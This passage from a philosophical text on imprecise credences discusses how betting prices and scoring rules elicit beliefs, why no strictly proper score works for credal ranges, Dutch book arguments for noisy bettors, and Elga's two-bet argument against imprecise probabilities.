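Here p is the price, E is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and α is the number of tickets B has to buy. If α is negative, he has to sell.

Suppose B's credence is 0.30. If he names 0.40, A can make him buy, and he expects to lose 10 cents a ticket. If he names 0.20, she can make him sell, and he expects to lose the same amount. He expects to break even on either side only if he names 0.30.

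An honest price is therefore the safest, but not always the most profitable. If B were sure that A would buy at any price below 0.50, he could name 0.49 and expect to gain 19 cents a ticket. If he thought she would choose her side by tossing a coin, every price would give him the same expected profit.

De Finetti acknowledged a related difficulty, that the opponent may have better information. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, consider the extreme case where A already knows whether the claim is true. Suppose B's credence is 0.30. If he names a price of 0.30, he loses 70 cents a ticket if the claim is true and 30 cents if it is false, so he expects to lose 42 cents. If he names 0, he loses a dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so he expects to lose 30 cents. He should name 0 whenever his credence is below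 0.50 and 1 whenever it is above, so his price shows only which side of 0.50 his credence is on.

Nau's remedy lets B name several prices and limit how much he will risk at each. For example, he might risk up to 1 dollar buying tickets at 0.30 but only 50 cents buying them at 0.40. If A can use only one of these offers in full, she does best to sell at 0.30 if her own probability is below 0.24, and at 0.40 if it is between 0.24 and 0.40. So B pays less per ticket when her choice shows that she thinks the claim very unlikely. The drawback is that his prices now depend partly on what he expects of her.

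### An honest price from a noisy judge

Noise can make honesty expensive for B even if A knows no more about the match than B does. In an appendix, Nash applies the earlier model, with the same noise and mix of matches, to de Finetti's procedure. The price is now B's number alone, so no second number offsets the errors in it.

For prices up to (1 − ε)/2, Nash's formula simplifies to

fair price = honest price × 2ε / [(1 − ε²) × ln((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))]

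When ε is 0.5, this raises low prices by about 21%, compared with 10% when two bettors average their numbers. Averaging over the possible true frequencies gives the fair prices in the middle of the range.

| B's honest price | Fair price if ε = 0.5 | A's best side | A's average gain per ticket at the honest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.121 | Buy | 2.1 cents |
| 0.20 | 0.243 | Buy | 4.3 cents |
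| 0.30 | 0.341 | Buy | 4.1 cents |
| 0.40 | 0.419 | Buy | 1.9 cents |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | Either | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.757 | Sell | 4.3 cents |

B can protect himself by moving his price towards 0.50, for example from 0.20 to 0.243. Nash concludes that the procedure "punishes honesty, not dishonesty".

To exploit the honest prices in this way, A must know about the noise or discover it from her results. If she looked only at matches priced at 0.20, she would need about 400 of them before the gap between 20% and 24.3% was twice its standard error. She would also need to know that the mix of matches was stable, since a different mix can shrink or reverse the correction.

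However, A can profit without knowing about the noise if she has her own opinion of the match. Suppose her number is as noisy as B's, with independent errors, and she buys when it is above his price and sells when it is below. When B honestly names 0.20, she gains about 5.0 cents a ticket on average. If he moves the price to 0.243, she still gains about 4.5 cents. Nash's claim that a perfectly adjusted price should leave B indifferent to A's choice of side holds only if her choice carries no information about the match. When A uses her own judgement, B faces a mild version of the problem de Finetti described, that of betting against a better-informed opponent.

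Whether the adjusted price is dishonest depends on which number counts as B's belief. If B knows that matches he first puts at 0.20 are won 24.3% of the time, then 0.243 is his considered credence, and he is honest to name it. De Finetti's procedure then measures his considered credence rather than his first impression. An observer who knew the amount of noise and the mix of matches could work back from 0.243 to 0.20, but one who knew neither could not tell whether 0.243 was a first impression or an adjusted price.

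### What a forced price measures

Now suppose B's credence is a range from 0.30 to 0.60. He can still name a single price if he has to, but no price in the range is best under every probability in it. Mark Kaplan calls the demand for preferences that yield an exact number "falsely precise". B has to meet that demand under this procedure, but he can do so without having an exact credence.

The price he names depends on how he makes decisions. If he wants to minimize his worst expected loss, whichever side A picks, he will name 0.45, which makes that loss 15 cents a ticket. Someone with an exact credence of 0.45 would name the same price, so A cannot tell from the price whether his credence is exact.

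Letting B name both a buying price and a selling price avoids this, but Jon Williamson objects that the gap between the two prices may reflect caution about betting instead of belief. For example, a dealer with an exact credence of 0.45 who wants a margin of 0.15 on each side will offer to buy at 0.30 and sell at 0.60, the same prices B would name.

A well-informed opponent makes the ambiguity worse. If A knows the outcome, she will buy from B at 0.60 when the claim is true and sell to him at 0.30 when it is false. As Schervish and colleagues note, B can avoid losing only by offering to buy at 0 and sell at 1. Those prices would be the same whatever he believed.

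Williamson's objection is a good reason not to define imprecise credences by two-sided prices. It doesn't show that nobody has imprecise credences, since a person may have a belief that no betting procedure can measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a belief from its elicitation, the attempt to get a person to report it.

### Replacing the opponent with a penalty

De Finetti's later method needs no opponent. A forecaster states a number, p, and receives a penalty that depends only on p and on whether the claim turns out to be true. A rule for setting such penalties is called a scoring rule. De Finetti used the squared-error score, also known as the Brier score, in which the penalty is (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false.

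For a forecaster with credence c, the expected penalty is

c × (1 − p)² + (1 − c) × p² = c(1 − c) + (p − c)²

The first term on the right does not depend on her report. The second is zero if she reports her credence and positive otherwise, so her credence is the only best report. A scoring rule is strictly proper if this holds for every exact credence.

Squaring the distance is essential. The last column below shows what happens if the penalty is the distance itself.

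| Report, with a credence of 0.30 | Squared penalty if true | Squared penalty if false | Expected squared penalty | Expected penalty if it is the distance itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last column contains the same 42 and 30 cents that B expected to lose to an opponent who knew the outcome. The opponent's profit on each ticket is the difference between B's price and what the ticket turns out to be worth, so B in effect faces a score that is not strictly proper.

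The squared-error score is a bundle of bets. It works as if small tickets that pay out if the claim is true were on sale at every price from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who reported a probability p had to buy every ticket priced below p. If the claim is false, she loses the price q of each ticket she bought. If it is true, she misses a gain of 1 − q on each ticket she didn't buy. Added up over all prices, these come to p²/2 and (1 − p)²/2, half the squared-error penalties. Schervish had proved earlier that every proper score for a single claim is a bundle of this kind, and that it is strictly proper if every interval of prices contains some of the tickets.

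No opponent can exploit a noisy forecaster's report, since nobody chooses a side after seeing it. She still does slightly better by reporting her considered credence rather than her first impression. Under Nash's assumptions, a forecaster whose first impression is 0.20 reduces her expected penalty by about 0.002 if she reports 0.243 instead. Schervish and colleagues warn that forecasters who are scored can also have reason to answer strategically when the value of the currency depends on whether the claim is true. For example, if the money were worth twice as much to her when the claim was true, a forecaster with a credence of 0.30 would do best to report about 0.46.

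### Why no single penalty works for a range

A forecaster whose credence runs from 0.30 to 0.60 wants the tickets priced below 0.30 and doesn't want those priced above 0.60. Any exact report also commits her to buying or refusing each ticket priced in between. The natural solution is to let her report the range and find a penalty that gives her an incentive to do so.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that this is impossible if the penalty is a single number that varies smoothly with the report. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, gives a simpler version and draws a philosophical conclusion from it. The difficulty is easiest to see with the widest range, from 0 to 1, and the squared-error score. An exact report of 0.50 receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. By symmetry, the range should also receive the same penalty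 whether the claim is true or false, which leaves three cases:

- If the penalty is above 0.25, the range does worse than 0.50 whatever happens, so nobody has a reason to report it.
- If it is below 0.25, the range does better than 0.50 whatever happens, so even someone who knows that a coin is fair should report the range.
- If it is exactly 0.25, the range and 0.50 tie whatever happens, so the penalty gives nobody a reason to prefer one to the other.

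Other ranges face the same problem. Each exact report has one penalty if the claim is true and another if it is false, and these pairs form a continuous curve on a graph. If a range's pair lies on the side of the curve with higher penalties, some exact report beats the range in both cases. If it lies on the side with lower penalties, the range beats some exact report in both cases. If it lies on the curve, the range ties with an exact report. The two ends of a range can vary independently, but the curve has only one dimension, so the ranges cannot all have separate points on it.

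Schoenfield addresses the view that rational credences are those that best serve the aim of accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth. Schoenfield argues that anyone who holds this view must deny that any evidence requires an imprecise credence, and has trouble even permitting one.

### Which assumption to give up

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove a slightly more general version of the theorem and consider which assumption a defender of ranges should drop. Letting the penalty jump doesn't help, because it would have to jump almost everywhere. James Joyce would drop the assumption that the penalty is a single number, since a person whose credence is indeterminate may also be an indeterminate distance from the truth. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that exact credences about several claims raise a similar problem. For example, if Jim is right about rain in Seattle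 but wrong about where Munich is, his overall accuracy depends on how much weight each claim gets.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler propose dropping strictness, so that a rational person may consider some other belief states as accurate as her own, but none more accurate. With a few mild conditions, it follows that the penalty for a range must equal the penalty for some exact number within it, such as the midpoint. They concede that such a scoring rule is useless to an experimenter, because a forecaster with a credence of 0.50 could just as well report a range of 0 to 1. They don't consider this an objection to imprecise credences, because people defend those as a response to evidence, not as a way to be accurate. As a comparison, they imagine Bill, who correctly believes that President Chester Arthur had mutton chops, but only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. A historian's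 belief that Arthur had them is better supported than Bill's but no more accurate.

This defends ranges against the charge of irrationality but gives up on measuring them with a score. Jason Konek still hopes for a useful score and instead rejects the assumption that no range should score better than an exact probability in every outcome. Builes and colleagues object that a person who valued accuracy in this way would sometimes have to abandon a credence that matched a known chance. For instance, if the range from 0 to 1 had a penalty of 0.20, she should adopt it even for a coin she knew to be fair. This is a serious problem, because both sides agree that an exact credence is right for such a coin.

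Levinstein denies that ranges need a penalty of their own. In *Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences*, he argues that the theorems don't count against imprecise credences if these are indeterminate credences. Following William James, he adds that a rational person can value truth in many ways, and he uses this to explain how someone who cares only about truth could end up with an indeterminate credence. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* reaches a more guarded conclusion, that only some measures of accuracy, combined with only some decision rules, favor imprecision. These replies may answer the accuracy argument against imprecise credences, but an experimenter still needs a way to get people to report them.

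### Asking for a set

Schervish and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that keeps an ordinary strictly proper score for exact forecasts. The experimenter identifies every exact forecast that a person considers acceptable under that score, rather than scoring a set. Which forecasts she accepts depends on her decision rule. For example, a committee whose two members have credences of 0.30 and 0.60 would accept only those two forecasts under Levi's rule, but every forecast from 0.30 to 0.60 under maximality.

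Under the worst-case rule, the method yields only one number. With the squared-error score, the committee would report 0.50, because the penalty is then 0.25 whatever happens. With another strictly proper score that Schervish and colleagues describe, it would report about 0.58. Under the same rule, it would name a price of 0.45 in de Finetti's procedure. The three numbers differ even though the committee's beliefs are the same, which supports Kaplan's complaint about forcing people to be exact.

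Even under the more helpful scoring rules, a single choice by someone with an imprecise credence reveals only one forecast she finds acceptable, and the score gives her no reason to list the others. An experimenter could ask her to choose many times, but someone with an exact but noisy credence would also give a spread of forecasts, so the spread alone would not show that her credence is imprecise.

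Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, score the set itself by adding a random draw. After the forecaster reports a range, the person who will use the forecast draws a weight λ at random and turns the range into one number:

number used = (1 − λ) × lower end + λ × upper end

The user acts on this number, and the forecaster receives a share of the resulting gain or loss. She knows how likely each weight is, but not which one the user will draw. If she knew that λ would be 0.5, she could report 0.45 instead of 0.30 to 0.60 without affecting her payment. Because the weight is random, her expected payment depends on both ends of the range, not just the midpoint.

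With squared-error penalties and all weights equally likely, misreporting the lower end by d and the upper end by e adds (d² + de + e²)/3 to the expected penalty, which is zero only if both ends are correct. If the true range is 0.30 to 0.60, reporting a single value of 0.45 adds 0.0075, and exaggerating the range to 0.20 to 0.70 adds about 0.0033.

The method avoids the impossibility result because the penalty also depends on the draw. But it assumes that for each possible λ, the forecaster uses λ to weight her own probabilities when she calculates her expected penalty. If she always used the midpoint of her range instead, she would minimise her expected penalty by reporting 0.45, and her report would not reveal her range, even with the random draw. Singh and colleagues argue that she needs the user's weights because her own beliefs don't tell her how to choose between reports. Their method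 therefore elicits a range only from a forecaster who adopts those weights.

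## Can someone with noisy or imprecise credences be made to lose for certain?

Even if nobody can measure a person's range of credences, she still needs prices to bet at, and those prices might expose her to a Dutch book. The spectator whose credence in a home win runs from 0.30 to 0.60 will pay up to 0.30 for a ticket that pays a dollar on a home win, and up to 0.40 for a ticket against it. She will sell the same tickets for no less than 0.60 and 0.70. A bookmaker who bought both from her would therefore lose money, because they would cost at least 1.30 and pay only a dollar. If 0.30 and 0.40 were her exact credences, she would also sell at those prices, and he could buy the pair for 0.70 and be sure of a profit.

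### Two tests for buying prices

Walley replaced the rules of probability with two conditions on buying prices, which *Exchangeable lower previsions* (De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda, 2008) states compactly. Let X be what a bet returns (1 or 0 for a ticket), and let B(X) be the highest price a person will pay for the bet. If she buys a quantity λ at that price, her gain is λ × (X − B(X)).

Her prices avoid sure loss if no combination of purchases loses money in every possible case. In symbols, for any bets and any quantities of zero or more,

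highest possible value of [λ₁(X₁ − B(X₁)) + … + λₙ(Xₙ − B(Xₙ))] ≥ 0

Buying prices of 0.60 for a claim and 0.60 for its negation fail this test, as in the earlier example of rain. Prices of 0.30 and 0.40 pass because, although either ticket may lose on its own, the pair costs 0.70 and always returns a dollar.

The stricter condition is coherence. It requires that a person's price for one bet is not lower than the price her other purchases already commit her to:

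highest possible value of [λ₁(X₁ − B(X₁)) + … + λₙ(Xₙ − B(Xₙ)) − λ₀(X₀ − B(X₀))] ≥ 0

Suppose she will pay up to 0.40 for a ticket on a home win, 0.20 for one on a draw, and 0.50 for one that pays on either result. As exact credences, these numbers would expose her to a Dutch book. But someone who has only named buying prices has not agreed to sell anything, so she avoids sure loss. Her prices are still incoherent:

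(home win − 0.40) + (draw − 0.20) − (either − 0.50) = −0.10 in every case

She would pay 0.60 for two tickets that together return exactly what the third returns, so 0.50 is too little for the third. For any two claims that exclude each other, coherence therefore requires that

B(one or the other) ≥ B(the first) + B(the second)

The two sides must be equal if credences are exact. A buying price of 0.70 for the third ticket would also be coherent, since she may be fairly sure that the home team will not lose but unsure how to divide that probability between a win and a draw.

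Avoiding sure loss is a weak test by itself. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out that a person can pass it while refusing to pay even the least a bet can return, such as by paying at most 90 cents for a certain dollar. This person misses good bets but does not lose money. De Cooman and colleagues show that anyone whose prices avoid sure loss can make them coherent by raising some of them, and that one set of increases is the smallest that works. In the football example, she only has to raise 0.50 to 0.60.

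Coherence also connects buying prices with selling prices. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, imagines Jack, a game-show contestant who will draw a ball from an urn. One prize is worth 10,000 euros if the ball is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. Another is worth nothing, 5,000 and 9,000 respectively. If Jack pays 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second, he spends 10,500 and wins at most 10,000. He then lowers his price for the second prize to 4,000 and decides to sell it only for more than 6,000. That avoids a sure loss, but it is still incoherent:

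| Jack's gain in euros | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first prize for 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
| Sell the second prize for 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −4,000 |

Selling the second prize for 5,000 is never worse than a purchase he already accepts, so he has no reason to demand 6,000.

### Why prices from a credal set pass

A person who takes her buying prices from a credal set passes both tests. Her price for each bet is its lowest expected value across the set, so under any one probability function in the set, every purchase has an expected gain of zero or more. The proof that a person with exact credences avoids sure loss then applies to her too, using that function.

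For coherence, the choice of function matters. Pick the one that gives the extra bet, X₀, its lowest expected value. By this function, X₀ − B(X₀) has an expected value of zero, so subtracting it makes no difference, and the purchases still have an expected gain of zero or more. (If no function in the set reaches the lowest value, some come as close to it as one likes, which is enough.)

*Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley 1999) also states the converse, that coherent lower probabilities always come from some set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an exact analogue of de Finetti's version of the Dutch book theorem, with more reasonable premises. Without de Finetti's assumption of one price for both sides of a bet, the ordinary Dutch book argument does not refute imprecise credences.

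However, this protection depends on how the spectator bets inside the gap. In the credal set whose midpoints for a home win, a draw and an away win were 0.45, 0.35 and 0.35, betting at the midpoints means paying $1.15 for three tickets, exactly one of which pays a dollar, so she loses 15 cents whatever the result. Maximality can also lead to a certain loss if she applies it to one offer at a time, because it permits her to buy a ticket at $0.55 and sell it at $0.35, losing 20 cents. Under Bewley's inertia she would decline both offers.

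The tests are also easy to pass. A person who pays nothing for any uncertain ticket, and sells none for less than a dollar, is coherent whatever her evidence. Miranda notes that Walley himself thought coherence could be too weak to capture all of rationality.

### A noisy bettor at two moments

Nash argues that noisy bettors are also safe from Dutch books. In his model, evidence for a claim counts equally against its negation, so each judgement produces two probabilities that add up to 1. A noisy bettor is therefore as safe at any single moment as anyone else with exact credences.

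The guarantee lasts only until she judges again. Suppose she puts the probability of a home win at 0.60 in the morning and buys a ticket at that price. In the afternoon, having learned nothing new, she puts it at 0.40 and sells the ticket at that price. She has lost 0.20 whatever the result. Selling at 0.40 is equivalent to buying the opposite ticket for 0.60, so she has in effect paid 1.20 for a certain dollar, like the person who fails Walley's first test.

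A change of 0.20 would not be unusual, given the variation that Sundh and colleagues found. Still, one unlucky round trip is not a Dutch book, because her numbers could have come in the opposite order and she would have gained 0.20. To exploit her reliably, an opponent needs a plan that works in either order, such as offering all day to sell tickets at 0.60 and buy them at 0.40. Suppose the true frequency is 0.50 and Nash's ε is 0.5, so that her numbers are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. She will buy after 30% of her judgements, sell after another 30% and otherwise decline. Each matched purchase and sale costs her 20 cents. Over 100 independent judgements she will make about 27 such pairs on average, so she loses about $5.40 on them regardless of the result, besides whatever she wins or loses on the unmatched tickets.

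The opponent doesn't need to have an opinion about the match or know what she will say next. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) explains that buying and selling the same bet can produce a sure loss if a person's lowest selling price is below her highest buying price. Over a day, this bettor's buying price rises as high as 0.75 and her selling price falls as low as 0.25. Her loss is very probable but not certain, because all her numbers could happen to be above 0.40.

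### Planned changes of mind

Philosophers call a guaranteed loss from bets at different times a diachronic Dutch book. David Lewis devised the best-known example, which Teller (1973) published in *Conditionalization and observation*, crediting the argument entirely to Lewis. It supports conditionalization, the rule that if a person learns that E is true, her new credence in a claim A should equal her old credence in A given E. That is her old credence in "A and E" divided by her old credence in E.

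Suppose a bettor gives a probability of 0.50 to the home striker being fit, and 0.60 to a home win if he is. But she plans to lower her credence in a home win to 0.40 if she hears that he is fit. Before the news, a bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

- for 0.30, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the striker is fit and the home team wins
- for 0.30, a ticket that pays 0.60 if he is not fit
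- for 0.10, a ticket that pays 0.20 if he is fit

If the striker is fit, the bookmaker then buys a ticket on a home win from her at her new price of 0.40.

| Her gain or loss | Not fit | Fit, home win | Fit, no home win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the three tickets | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| What the three tickets pay | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Later sale at 0.40 | none | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

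In *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?*, Armendt stresses that the bookmaker in Lewis's argument knows no more than the bettor. He does need to know her plan, because he must know which way her credence will move before he can choose the first three bets. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, a person who settles on a new credence only after learning the news is not open to a Dutch book, however she chooses it.

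Conditionalization requires a bettor's credence to stay the same when there is no news. A noisy bettor breaks this rule, but she does not plan to break it in any particular way, so Lewis's argument does not apply to her directly. It does apply if she can predict her own noise. Suppose her credence in a home win is 0.60 this morning, she thinks there is a 0.50 chance that she will put it at 0.40 this afternoon, and she believes that the afternoon number will carry no information about the match. If "the striker is fit" is replaced with "I will say 0.40 this afternoon", the same bets cost her 10 cents whatever happens.

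Such a bettor violates the principle of Reflection, which requires a person's current credence in a claim, given that her credence at some later time will be r, to be r. Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that violating Reflection exposes a person to a diachronic Dutch book. In some cases, though, violating it seems plainly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes two from 1991. William Talbott imagines a woman who remembers eating spaghetti last night and should not lower her credence in it today, even though she expects that in a year she will have forgotten and will give it a probability of only 0.10. David Christensen imagines a man who should not start believing he can fly just because he has taken a drug that will soon convince him he can.

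Christensen concludes that losing to bets made at different times need not reveal an irrational inconsistency. But this reply would also excuse the bettor who planned to misuse the news about the striker. Christopher Hitchcock suggests looking at what the bookmaker has to know. After a year the woman has forgotten her first bets as well as her dinner, so the bookmaker succeeds only because he remembers something she does not. This doesn't help with the drug, which leaves the man's memory intact. Rachael Briggs separates books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only self-doubt, and puts violations of Reflection in the second group. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that Briggs's test for coherence is too strict.

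The noisy bettor is harder to excuse than either of these people. Her evidence and the quality of her judgement are the same in the afternoon as in the morning, so she has no reason to prefer either number. Her avoidable mistake is to let the afternoon number replace the morning one. If she treated them as two equally good opinions, she would end up near 0.50. Had she expected to do this, her credence in a home win given an afternoon number of 0.40 would also have been about 0.50, and the bookmaker would have had no difference to exploit. She might still buy at 0.60 and sell at 0.50, but so might anyone who receives bad news between the two bets.

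### What a protective spread costs

Someone who cannot keep track of her earlier credences can protect herself by keeping a gap between her buying and selling prices. Suppose her credences range from 0.25 to 0.75 and a ticket pays $1 if she wins the bet. She can buy only at 25 cents or less and sell only at 75 cents or more, so she gains at least 50 cents on every ticket she both buys and sells.

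This requires her to know where her range lies. If she knows only that it is 0.50 wide, she can subtract 0.25 from her current number to get a buying price and add 0.25 to get a selling price. With a current number of 0.60, she would buy at 0.35 and sell at 0.85. Her buying price never exceeds 0.50 and her selling price never falls below it, so again she cannot lose money on a round trip.

The drawback is that she turns down many good bets. With fixed limits of 0.25 and 0.75, she refuses to buy a ticket at 0.40 even though it is worth 0.50. The next table gives average gains per offer when the true frequency is 0.50 and the offers contain no information about the match. In the first two columns, she may buy or sell one ticket at a single quoted price. In the last column, the opponent sells at 0.60 and buys at 0.40.

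| Bettor | Prices spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Prices spread evenly from 0.40 to 0.60 | Opponent with two prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact credence of 0.50 | 25.0 cents | 5.0 cents | 0 |
| Noisy, no spread | 22.9 cents | 1.3 cents | −6.0 cents |
| Noisy, with the fixed spread | 18.8 cents | 0 | 0 |

When ticket prices are random, noise costs her about 2 cents per offer and the spread costs her another 4. She still makes money without the spread, because most of her mistakes are on tickets priced close to their true value, so she loses little on each. The spread saves her at least as much as it costs only against an opponent who profits from both buying from her and selling to her.

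If she can write her numbers down, she has a cheaper defence. She can't lose on a round trip if she fixes any price and never buys above it or sells below it. The average of nine independent judgements would be a good price to use, since it would typically be within about 0.05 of the true frequency. In the first column of the table, it would earn her about 24.8 cents an offer, almost as much as an exact credence of 0.50.

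A person whose range comes from unspecific evidence can't narrow it by averaging, so she has to keep her gap and decline any bets that fall inside it. These may include pairs of bets that together guarantee a gain.

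## Is it irrational to refuse two bets that together guarantee a gain?

The spectator whose credence in a home win runs from 0.30 to 0.60 might decline to buy a ticket at 0.40 and decline to sell one at 0.50. If she accepted both bets, she would gain 10 cents whatever the result. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never refuse both bets in such a pair, and that no acceptable theory of imprecise credences can explain why. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires exact credences.

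### Bet A and Bet B

Suppose Sally's credence that it will rain tomorrow runs from 0.10 to 0.80. Someone offers her Bet A, which loses 10 dollars if it rains and wins 15 if it doesn't. As soon as she answers, he offers her Bet B, which wins 15 dollars if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't. If a ticket pays 1 dollar when it rains, Bet A is equivalent to selling 25 tickets at 0.60 dollars each, and Bet B to buying 25 at 0.40.

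Sally knows in advance that both offers are coming. She learns nothing about the weather between the two offers, and her opinion stays the same. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

| Bets she accepts | Gain if it rains | Gain if it doesn't | Expected gain if rain has probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A only | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p |
| B only | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 |
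| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She need not take both. Someone with an exact credence above 0.60 would expect to do better with Bet B alone, and someone with one below 0.40 would expect to do better with Bet A alone. But the expected gains of the two bets add up to 5 whatever p is, so at least one of them is positive, and a person with an exact credence always accepts at least one bet.

As Sally's probability goes from 0.10 to 0.80, the expected gain from Bet A falls from 12.50 dollars to −5, and the expected gain from Bet B rises from −7.50 to 10. Each bet has a positive expected gain at some of her probabilities and a negative one at others, so each looks optional on its own. If she refuses both, she gets nothing when she could have had 5 dollars for certain. No single probability would justify refusing both, because refusing Bet A makes sense only at 0.60 or above and refusing Bet B only at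 0.40 or below.

The same holds for any range, because every range contains two different prices, and buying at the lower price while selling at the higher one guarantees a gain.

### The premises

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, reconstructs Elga's argument as a set of constraints that no decision rule can meet. Spelled out, the premises are:

- If a perfectly rational person can have imprecise credences, there must be an acceptable rule for choosing with them.
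- An acceptable rule forbids Sally to refuse both bets.
- An acceptable rule does not make her bet as if she had an exact credence.
- An acceptable rule makes the same demands in any two situations that are alike in every respect she cares about.
- No rule meets all three conditions.

Permissive rules, such as Levi's and maximality, let her refuse both. Levi foresaw this consequence and endorsed it, because he thought a rational person need not use the same probability in two separate choices. Teddy Seidenfeld was also untroubled by it. He had heard that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at generous odds, and replied that he was sure cowards could be rational.

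Under the midpoint rule she accepts both bets, because at a credence of 0.45 Bet A has an expected value of 3.75 dollars and Bet B 1.25 dollars. Elga objects that the rule also makes her value a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the proposition is true at exactly 45 dollars. If her evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it is odd for it to support a price of exactly 45 dollars.

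Elga considers three ways to forbid Sally from refusing both bets while still letting her refuse Bet B if Bet A was never offered. One proposal is that her actions narrow her credence. Once she refuses Bet A, her range shrinks to between 0.60 and 0.80, and she then has to accept Bet B. But this would require people to change their opinions without new evidence. Someone unsure whether it will rain would have to become confident of rain after putting on a poncho, or confident of dry weather after putting on a suede jacket.

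On another, she forms a plan when she refuses Bet A, and the plan commits her to Bet B. The remaining proposal allows each refusal but forbids the sequence of two. Elga has the same objection to both. Compare Sally after she has refused Bet A with Sally when nobody has ever offered it to her. Accepting Bet B would have the same consequences in the two situations, her beliefs about rain are the same, and she cares only about money. So rationality can't require her to accept Bet B in one situation but not the other. A bare rule against breaking plans, Elga adds, is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. (Philosophers who defend "resolute choice", such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, disagree, because people who keep to their plans sometimes do better.)

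### Working backwards from the last bet

The weakest premise turned out to be that no rule meets all the conditions. Elga had originally counted the worst-case rule among those that let Sally refuse both bets, since she would refuse either one if it came alone. But she knows that Bet B is coming, so she can work out what she would do about it before she answers Bet A:

| Her answer to Bet A | Worst expected gain if she then accepts B | Worst expected gain if she then refuses B | What she would do |
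|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 5 | −5 | Accept B |
| Refuse | −7.50 | 0 | Refuse B |

She is therefore certain to gain 5 dollars if she accepts Bet A and gains nothing if she refuses it, so she accepts both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that the argument fails against the worst-case rule. He credits the point to Seidenfeld, who had pressed it by email, and to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, who made it independently. In the same note, he also corrects the claim that people who follow the midpoint rule bet as if they had exact credences. Sarah Moss had found a counterexample, and the three midpoints that added up to 1.15 show how one can arise.

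Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that the worst-case rule never leads Sally to refuse both bets, whatever her range of probabilities. If her lowest probability of rain is above 0.40, Bet B has a positive expected gain even in the worst case, so she would accept it after refusing Bet A. If her lowest probability is 0.40 or less, she would accept Bet A, because refusing it has a worst-case expected gain of at most zero, while accepting it guarantees her at least 5 dollars if she adds Bet B. With a range of 0.10 to 0.30, for example, she would accept Bet A and refuse Bet B, since Bet A alone has an expected gain of at least 7.50 dollars.

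The proof assumes that she knows her own credal set, is certain that it won't change, will remember her first answer and is certain to follow the same rule next time. Under the same assumptions, Levi's rule and maximality still allow her to refuse both bets, and Bewley's inertia would make her refuse both. She would not accept Bet A alone, because not every probability in her credal set makes it better than no bet. If she already held Bet A, she would not add Bet B, because not every probability in the set makes holding both better than holding Bet A alone.

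The worst-case rule also passes the test that Elga used against plans. Sally refuses Bet B whether she has refused Bet A or was never offered it. She accepts Bet B only after accepting Bet A, because the two bets together guarantee a gain, and someone who cares about money has reason to treat that case differently.

This reply has drawbacks. Elga wanted a rule that left Bet B optional on its own, but the worst-case rule forbids taking it. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, calls the rule "too precise" because it ranks every pair of options, whereas credal sets were meant partly to let people leave some options unranked. Elga's erratum adds that someone who follows the rule must sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

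### Does a rule have to forbid two refusals?

Elga offers no argument for the premise that Sally must accept at least one bet, beyond asking readers to picture someone who refuses both. Chandler points out that the premise doesn't follow from the principle that nobody should choose an option if another available option is better whatever happens. Accepting both bets is better whatever happens than refusing both, but Sally never faces a choice between those two options, because she decides on Bet A first and on Bet B later.

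If someone offered Sally all four combinations at once, even maximality would rule out taking neither bet, since taking both is better under every probability. Elga's argument therefore depends on her making two decisions instead of one. A natural objection is that the short gap between the decisions makes no difference, because Sally controls both and knows it. This objection treats the two decisions as a unit, which Elga refuses to do when Sally considers Bet B after refusing Bet A.

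In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices without them. As Bradley later explains their view, a rule is defective if it forces someone into a result that is certain to be worse than another she could have had, but not if it merely permits such a result. Maximality permits Sally to refuse both bets but doesn't force her to, since she may accept either one. This standard is coherent but low. A person who can see that she is about to give up 5 dollars for nothing might expect a theory of rational choice to rule that out.

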